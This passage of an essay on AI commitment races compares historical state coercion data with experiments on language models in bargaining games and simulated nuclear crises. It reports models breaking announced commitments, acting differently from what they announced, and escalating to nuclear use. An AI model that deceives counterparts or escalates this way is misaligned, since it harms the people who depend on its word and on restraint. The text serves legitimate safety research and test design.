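Both *g* and *c* depend on what would happen without the threat. In the earlier division of 10 units, an agent that demands 8 needs a success rate above about 63% if it could otherwise have an even split. If the other agent would otherwise commit first and leave it with 2, it only needs a success rate above 25%.

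At the historical success rate of 41.4%, an agent that demanded 8 units would average about 3.3. This is less than it would get from an even split but more than it would get by giving in, so the agent would have reason to make the demand if it expected to be coerced itself, but not if it expected a fair deal.

In Chicken, the same success rate would be too low to make a threat worthwhile. With the payoffs used earlier, even a driver who would otherwise have to give way would need a success rate above about 71% to gain from making one.

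It is hard to say whether states' threats have been worthwhile, because nobody has measured *g* and *c* for each threat. A state whose threat fails can often drop the matter with modest damage to its reputation. It may also get what it wanted by force, as the coalition did in Kuwait, although with much greater losses. An agent that has bound itself can't drop the matter, so a failed demand will usually harm it more than it would harm a government.

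### The threats that nobody counts

States are more likely to threaten targets they expect to give in, so the recorded success rate probably exceeds the rate they would get by threatening everyone. But a target may also concede before anyone threatens it, and datasets of threats leave out that kind of success.

Suppose a state wants something from each of 100 others. Forty of them concede quietly before it makes a demand. It then threatens 30 of the rest, and 12 comply. It leaves the last 30 alone because they would certainly refuse. A historian would record 30 threats and a success rate of 40%. But the state got what it wanted from 52 of the 100, and if it had threatened all 60 that hadn't already conceded, only 20% would have complied. The recorded rate is therefore a poor guide to how much the state gains from its power and to whether a threat against an arbitrary target would succeed.

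Downes and Glaser doubt that many silent concessions to nuclear states, made before any threat, have gone unnoticed. A state would concede in advance only over something important, and they know of no examples. The target also has a reason to wait, because the threat may never come and the target can usually still give in if it does. This argument is persuasive for governments, whose large concessions are hard to hide, but less so for AIs that settle their bargaining policies in advance by predicting each other, since every concession would be silent in acausal bargaining, where the parties never communicate.

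Research on economic sanctions has the same problem. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott, who compiled the best-known record, rate about a third of sanctions as at least partly successful. Robert Pape replied in 1997 that only 5 of the 40 successes in an earlier version held up. But both counts mainly cover sanctions that governments imposed, usually because the target hadn't given in to the threat of them. Daniel Drezner argued in 2003 that researchers who study only imposed sanctions miss many cases in which economic coercion worked. The dispute over those 40 cases therefore doesn't settle how often *threats* of sanctions succeed.

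Selection also makes it hard to tell what makes threats succeed. Downes and Glaser draw on a model by the political scientist James Fearon, in which governments take each other's known strength into account before a crisis begins. A weak state that defies a strong one anyway is likely to care a great deal about the issue. Strong challengers may have a low success rate because the targets that resist them are unusually determined, and the low rate doesn't mean that an agent would do better by becoming weaker.

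Sechser and Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear states fail more often because they make threats over harder issues, such as territory or leadership. About 51% of nuclear states' demands concerned these issues, compared with 72% of other states'. Nuclear states also failed to win some things the target could easily have given up, such as the crew of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea captured in 1968. A statistical model that also estimated how likely each state was to make a threat gave similar results. These tests make selection a less likely explanation for the nuclear results, but they can't rule it out, because a target's determination is hard to observe. North Korea, for example, may have cared more about defying the United States than about the crew.

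An average success rate can also hide how tempting threats are. Suppose a state loses a quarter as much from a failed threat as it gains from a successful one, so its break-even success rate is 20%. It has four possible targets, whose chances of giving in are 60%, 40%, 25% and 10%, and it threatens only the first three. On average, about 42% of these threats succeed, which is close to Sechser's figure, yet each was worth making because its chance of success was above 20%.

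The record is therefore compatible with two opposite views of commitment races. On one view, targets refuse more often than not, even when they face stronger states, so an AI that studied history would learn not to expect submission. On the other, coercion works often enough that governments keep trying it, so an AI would learn to choose its targets well. I think the second view better explains why states made threats throughout the period, but it assumes that they were right to. They may have kept overestimating their chances, in which case history gives us more reason to worry about blunders than about the temptation to make threats that work.

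### Why AI threats might be different

Kokotajlo considers the objection that threats, submission to threats and costly fights are rare in human society today, and so might also be rare among AIs. Sechser's data give this objection some support, because dozens of states with many reasons to quarrel made only about 2.5 compellent threats a year in total.

But the number of episodes varied a great deal over time. There were 25 between 1920 and 1924, when new states in Eastern Europe were disputing their borders, and even more between 1935 and 1939, when Germany and Japan were expanding. The late 1920s and early 1950s together had only six. The count also leaves out threats by criminals. Ransomware gangs named more victims in three months of 2026 than states made threats in 84 years. Threats seem to be rare in some conditions and common in others, so the objection depends on which conditions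 AIs will face.

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo gives several reasons to expect AIs to differ from people. One is that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, while people can't make such commitments at will. His example of a person who makes one is Inigo Montoya, a fictional swordsman who devotes his life to revenge only after someone murders his father.

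Very few of the threats in Sechser's data involved this kind of commitment. Governments rarely set an explicit deadline, because they wanted to stay flexible. The nuclear cases are therefore mostly devastating threats without binding commitments. Sechser and Fuhrmann think nuclear threats fail largely because carrying one out would provoke a severe international backlash, and the issue at stake is rarely important enough to justify that. If the challenger bound itself to carry out the threat, it would remove this source of doubt. But they also point out that nuclear weapons are useless for capturing a city intact or rescuing hostages, and commitment wouldn't change that. The record is weak evidence against Kokotajlo here, because it shows that the ability to do enormous harm isn't enough, but not what would happen if the threat were also binding.

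He also expects AIs to find it easier to make their threats credible. The difference in success rates between threats with and without a show of force suggests that credibility helps, if mobilizing works by making it harder for the threatener to back down. But credibility doesn't guarantee submission. The day after the bombing of Hiroshima, most members of the Japanese cabinet knew that more atomic bombs might follow unless Japan surrendered. The cabinet still couldn't agree to surrender until the emperor intervened.

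Clearer signals can also reveal weakness. Chamberlain argues that American threats fail because the United States can now use force with so little sacrifice that threatening it no longer proves determination. Sechser replies that adversaries often read American intentions correctly. In 2011, President Obama said publicly that he wouldn't send ground troops to Libya, so Muammar Gaddafi knew how far the United States was prepared to go. If AIs could read each other's code, this would help only those that were truly bound to carry out their threats and would hurt those that were bluffing.

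AIs that understood each other this well might rarely make threats that fail, because they could tell in advance who would refuse. Close to 100% of their threats could succeed, leading to lopsided bargains but hardly any clashes. This wouldn't protect AIs that bind themselves before learning about each other. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a post that catalogues ways advanced AIs might bind themselves, adds that credible commitments and transparency can also stabilize agreements that benefit everyone.

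Kokotajlo's point that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against, and so quicker to make threats, fits the way states behave. In 163 of Sechser's 210 episodes, the challenger spent more on its military than the target did. But those threats succeeded less often than the other 47, and they account for 104 of the 123 failures. Being safe from retaliation may lead to more threats without making targets more likely to comply. In a commitment race, that would mean more clashes, because a clash occurs whenever a target refuses a binding threat.

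Kokotajlo also thinks reputation will restrain AIs less than it restrains people. If strong states' threats often fail because their targets fear encouraging further demands, the historical success rate may underestimate how often threats would succeed in a bargain that happens only once. In that case, the data support him on this point.

His last reply is that an AI should be less likely than people to make brutal threats or get into damaging fights. Sechser's figures show why matching the human rate might not be good enough. Targets didn't fully comply in 123 episodes. If each of those had carried a 1% chance of a catastrophic war, the chance of at least one such war over the whole period would have been about 71%.

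*Ballots and Blackmail*, a study that uses data on compellent threats, finds that two democracies are significantly less likely to coerce each other than other pairs of states. Yet democracies made about 36% of the threats in Sechser's data, while accounting for about 32% of states over the period. Their restraint seems to depend on whom they are dealing with, so two AIs might each behave well towards others of their own kind and still threaten each other.

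## How current AI systems handle threats and commitments

Researchers can also test AI systems directly instead of reasoning from how states behave. Most of these tests put large language models, the systems behind chatbots, into bargaining games, negotiations or simulated crises. The results relevant to commitment races are how often models yield to a committed demand, how often they bind themselves early if they can, and whether different models consider the same split fair.

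### Giving in to threats

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) built 101 scenarios containing threats. In one, a dishonest company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless its owner buys a listing in the company's directory. The model has to decide whether to give in. The researchers collected 20 answers per scenario from models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

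In preliminary trials, some models seemed never to give in. But even strong models were often as likely to give in to a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as to a threat of real harm. Even Kokotajlo's cowards would ignore a threat that does them no harm. The researchers' explanation is that pointless threats are rare in training text, so a model may assume that anyone making one has some reason to expect it to work.

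The objectors hope for a model that never yields to threats. A model that yields to a threat about pizza is easier to exploit than any agent in Kokotajlo's argument. The study doesn't show which kind is more common. The researchers rewrote their instructions to make the answers more varied and to discourage yielding to pointless threats, so the later figures don't reflect the models' default behavior. The models also date from 2023 and 2024.

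Newer models can adapt more to the other player's attitude. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025) reports ultimatum games in which the researchers assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless attitude. As a greedy proposer, Claude Opus 4.8 offered an even split to greedy and fair responders but kept 89–90% of the money when the responder was selfless.

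This evidence supports both sides of the dispute. The even offers are what Yudkowsky's refusal rule is supposed to produce. But the same proposer took almost everything from a responder it could expect to yield, as one of Kokotajlo's bullies would. The model may also have offered an even split just because it is such a familiar answer.

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested whether responders follow the payoffs or a remembered script. He gave twelve freely downloadable models a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, with twenty games for each offer. In one version, a responder that rejected the offer received 40 points, so a responder that maximizes its points should reject anything below 40 and accept anything above it.

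Only one model did this, the only one whose developers had trained it specifically to reason. Two others moved their threshold part of the way to 40, two moved it in the wrong direction, and three never showed a threshold. Most of these models were therefore neither narrow consequentialists nor consistent refusers. One model is weak evidence that better reasoning makes a model more like a narrow consequentialist, but an experiment with stronger models also suggests this.

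That experiment uses a hold-up game. A seller can spend money to make a product more valuable to a particular buyer. Once the money is spent, the buyer can refuse to pay more than a token price, and a seller who foresees this won't invest. As this reasoning predicts, sellers in *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) invested only under a contract that ruled out renegotiation. In a further test, once the seller had invested, buyers would pay at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000.

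The buyers, like narrow consequentialists, ignored the seller's sacrifice. The researchers had told the agents to maximise profit, but removing that instruction changed none of the investment choices in the main versions of the game. The worriers can therefore point to frontier models that already reason the way their argument requires. The objectors can reply that a binding contract also solved the problem, and that the agents met only once, so they had no reputation to protect.

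Training can quickly change how readily a model concedes. According to *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026), standard fine-tuning taught a Gemma 4 model to concede on every item in a negotiation. Its exploitability score rose from 0.06 to 6.03, but its average payoff also rose, from 6.04 to 7.05, so a developer who checked only the payoff would have missed the problem. The paper's own training method raised the payoff to 10.93 and kept exploitability at 0.14, so a model can bargain well without becoming easy to exploit.

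### Recognising a committed driver

In *Self-Driving Negotiator* (Kumar, 2026), models play a version of Chicken at an unmarked intersection. The other driver is either committed to driving through or willing to yield, and the model has to work out which from the car's position and speed. A model that always goes ahead hits the committed drivers, while one that always stops gets stuck when the other driver yields too. In the harder versions, the two kinds of driver look the same until the model's car is close, or a committed driver brakes briefly to look like a yielder.

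Kumar tested six models on this and two similar tasks, a pedestrian who may be bluffing and a contested merge, normally with 200 runs per task. The best model succeeded 68% of the time on average. Models that often misread commitments would clash even if they were willing to give way. The scoring also gives a model credit for yielding to every committed driver. This is sensible on the road, but training a bargaining agent the same way would teach it to reward opponents for committing early.

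A larger study suggests that most models are cautious. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in 51,906 trials. Twenty models scored below 0.09 on a risk-taking index covering four games, two of them versions of Chicken.

If this means that current models dare about 9% of the time, they will rarely crash into each other. But with the payoffs used in earlier sections, an opponent would average 3.74 by daring against such a model and only 2.82 by swerving, so their caution makes them attractive targets for an agent that can commit. The index combines Chicken with two games about communication, so the rate for Chicken alone could be higher.

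### Simulated nuclear crises

The most detailed evidence about threats comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in a territorial crisis. Each model played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted what its opponent would do, announced an intention, and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and included eight kinds of concession.

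No model ever chose a concession. The mildest action any took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from alerts to actual strikes, and after 18% of those involving at least tactical nuclear weapons. Threats therefore led to escalation more often than compliance.

The 25% isn't directly comparable with Sechser's figure of 41.4% for threats between states, because de-escalating in Payne's simulation meant choosing a less aggressive action rather than meeting a demand. If only concessions count as compliance, the rate in the simulation was zero.

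An AI that learned from these games would have little reason to expect its opponents to back down, which supports the objectors. But the models kept escalating anyway, and that is evidence for the commitment race worry. They did so partly because the rules gave territory to whichever side escalated further. A model could therefore gain from aggression even if its opponent never backed down, and it would normally have lost territory by making a concession.

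The prompts may also have encouraged toughness. They described one leader as unpredictable and very tolerant of risk, and the other as worried about looking weak. Some told the aggressor that its opportunity might not come again. Claude, playing against a copy of itself, justified a huge escalation by saying that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", even though the simulation had no other rivals.

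Payne answers that every model played both leaders, and that the models behaved very differently under the same prompts. This is good evidence that the prompts don't explain the differences between models. The prompts could still explain what the models had in common, including the refusal to concede.

Deadlines made a large difference to who won:

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
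|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

(The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.)

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 said it would show restraint and did, and its opponents learned that they could safely escalate. With a deadline, it became much more aggressive as defeat approached. In one game it was restrained for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on turn 19, and a simulated accident turned the attack into all-out war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through. This fits the earlier point that a reputation from ordinary bargaining is a poor guide to what an agent will do when everything is at stake.

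The models could act differently from what they had announced. Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation, but at higher levels it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of cases. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only about half the time overall. The simulation is closer to the nuclear crises of the Cold War than to a commitment race, because either side could always have stopped.

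The games between copies of the same model provide some evidence about whether similar agents will coordinate. Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, used nuclear weapons by the fourth turn and finished the game by the seventh. Payne concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also found each other credible and played all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each pair played only one game, so the results show only that sharing the same training isn't enough to prevent conflict between two agents.

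### Promises and binding commitments

A model's word is often worth little. *When Agents Lie* measured how often models broke commitments they had announced in games lasting ten rounds, in groups made up of a single model. *When Agents Lie* (2026) gives these average rates:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma (sharing a restaurant bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol (avoiding a crowded bar) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
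| Tragedy of the Commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |

The rates changed greatly during a game, which the averages do not show. In a fifth game, about contributing to a public good, GPT broke 97% of its commitments in the first round and Claude broke all of them. By the last round, the rates had fallen to 5% and 8%. A single high-stakes bargain has only one round, so the first-round rates may be more relevant to it.

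*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that frontier models also readily break public promises in games played only once. But the researchers wrote these promises and assigned them to the models, so the models might not have regarded them as their own.

These results support the objection that others will have no reason to believe a commitment. If a current model announces that it will accept no less than 80%, its counterpart has good reason to wait and see whether it sticks to that.

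Some experiments let models make binding commitments instead of only announcing what they will do. *CoopEval* (2026) lets models sign contracts or hand their decisions to a mediator in games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, and records how often they do. This comes close to measuring whether models bind themselves when they can, but the contracts and mediators are designed to help the players cooperate. None of the experiments described here lets a model lock in a demand before it learns what its counterpart has locked in, so they can't show how often models would join a commitment race.

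There is slight evidence that training could push models in that direction. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes small language models trained to negotiate by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. The share of their messages containing phrases such as "final offer" and "non-negotiable" rose from 1% to 11% in one environment, from 3% to 23% in another, and from 2% to 43% in a simulated job interview. The models mostly remained polite.

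These phrases were not binding, and the models may only have learned that firm language gets better deals. Still, this is some evidence for the commitment race worry, because rewarding agents for good deals made them try to look committed. If the agents could make their final offers binding, training might teach them to do that too.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote Python programs to play games such as the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program received its opponent's code before play began, and the models wrote programs that analysed this code and adapted to it. Such a program can recognise a cooperative partner, but it may also give way to an opponent whose code shows that it will not adapt.

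*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which analysing an opponent's program was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. In the paper's own game, players write their strategies in ordinary prose, and a language model interprets them. This makes strategies easier to read, but a commitment is only as reliable as the model's interpretation of it.

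### Whether models share a notion of a fair split

In Affonso's study, most models that bargained with each other demanded an average of between 32% and 51% of the total. Two models at the top of this range would exceed the total by only two percentage points, and most pairs would leave some of it unclaimed. This is the best evidence so far that models from different developers might make compatible demands.

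But models can clash often even when their average demands are compatible. If two models each independently demand 40% half the time and 60% the other half, both average 50%, yet they clash in a quarter of their games. The games between different models also mainly involved cheaper ones. The most capable models in the study played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per combination.

Models' cooperation rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, but these rates didn't predict how much a model demanded when bargaining. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that cooperates in other games will bargain modestly.

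In ordinary negotiations, models nearly always reach a deal. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that buyers and sellers in simulated supply chains agreed in 98–99% of cases. But they took about three rounds, when ideal bargainers would have needed one or two. After losses from delay, the agents kept only about two-thirds of the available value. Haggling is much less dangerous than a clash, but these agents were free to keep making offers, unlike two agents bound to incompatible demands.

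Parties can reach an agreement without sharing a standard of fairness. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) assesses deals by whether they waste little and divide the gains fairly. The fairness standard is loose, since it would allow a 72 to 28 split if nothing was wasted. Even so, only about 8% of Claude's outcomes met both conditions, and about the same share of GPT-5.4's did. Claude wasted almost nothing in 21% of outcomes, but fewer than 40% of those were also fair.

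When models divide goods for other people, they seem to share some preferences. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) compared GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models with human subjects. The models more often chose divisions in which nobody would prefer someone else's share, and they tolerated large inequalities, while people cared more about everyone being equally satisfied. GPT-4o was closer to people than the other models. An AI and a human negotiator could therefore disagree about fairness even if most AIs agreed.

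Disagreement is most likely when the parties' positions differ, as Stastny and colleagues found with much simpler agents. Language models seem to have a similar weakness. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), self-interested agents that bargained over several resources and could write their own contracts performed poorly when their situations were asymmetric. The objectors' hope that capable agents will converge therefore has some support when an even split is the obvious answer, but much less in other cases.

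### Why the results may not carry over

Many of these games appear in textbooks, and models may be repeating what they have read. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that most models, like people, rejected more ultimatum offers when the researchers induced sadness or disgust. The paper suggests the models may have learned this from published descriptions of experiments on people. A model that rejects a $1 offer because people in experiments do might not refuse an unfair demand in an unfamiliar situation.

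Bin Tareaf also found that seeing a list in the same order can make models appear to coordinate. Groups of models had to agree on a name from a list and seemed to do so without negotiating. When he gave each agent the list in a different order, seven of the eight models he compared took one and a half to two and a half times as long to agree, and the eighth no longer agreed reliably. Models that appear to share a notion of fairness might similarly be responding to the same wording.

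Small changes in presentation can affect a model's choices more than the payoffs do. In one model Bin Tareaf tested, swapping the order of two options reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed what models decided. It also cites *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English. A model may therefore not have a single rate of yielding.

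Results also don't reliably carry over from one model version to the next. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% between OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% between Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash. Developers have since released much more capable systems. The stakes in all these games were also imaginary, so a model lost nothing if it refused to back down and caused a nuclear war in the game.

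These problems weaken the reassuring results as much as the alarming ones. I put more weight on the hold-up experiment than on the nuclear simulation, because its payoffs were explicit and its main results held without the instruction to maximise profit. But that experiment used only two frontier models and a simple game.

### Testing for hasty commitments

The Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 agenda proposes tests closer to the commitment race worry. The tests would check whether a model endorses irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, particularly safe Pareto improvements. A model would fail if it recommended a commitment that could rule out these alternatives, even if the user had asked for it. It would also fail if it made a high-stakes decision without first looking into such alternatives, despite having a clear reason to and enough time and tools.

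Other tests examine the reasoning behind a decision for mistakes. A model might misunderstand what a safe Pareto improvement is, reject one because it has misjudged the other side's incentives, or treat a question that experts still dispute as settled. These tests would help distinguish a model that commits for a good reason from one that hasn't thought of an alternative.

The researchers plan to begin with conversations, then have models negotiate through subordinate agents, and eventually use richer environments, including Payne's nuclear simulation. The agenda links to a preliminary example but doesn't report how often models fail. It says that, anecdotally, current models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even when given a lot of background material.

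The same month, Oesterheld's group published a related attempt to give models a surrogate goal, so that a threat to burn money would work as well as a threat to harm the user. Simply instructing models to adopt the goal worked poorly. A model that knows a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in to it, and the threatener would then prefer to threaten real harm.

Two other methods worked much better. One fine-tuned the model on suitable examples. The other split the task into three separate conversations. The model first detected a surrogate threat, then translated it into an ordinary one, and finally responded to the translation without seeing the original. Oesterheld and colleagues estimate that in situations without threats, the three-step method changed the model's choices by at most 1–5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. These results show that developers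 can build at least one of the safeguards into a language model, but not that a model would choose it unprompted.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that clear failures may turn up in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts, and it is unsure how much it can learn about future models from current ones. It also warns that attempts to fix the failures could backfire, for example by making models delay commitments that would have made a safe Pareto improvement possible. It therefore plans to focus on narrow, unambiguous mistakes and leave models' general bargaining style alone.
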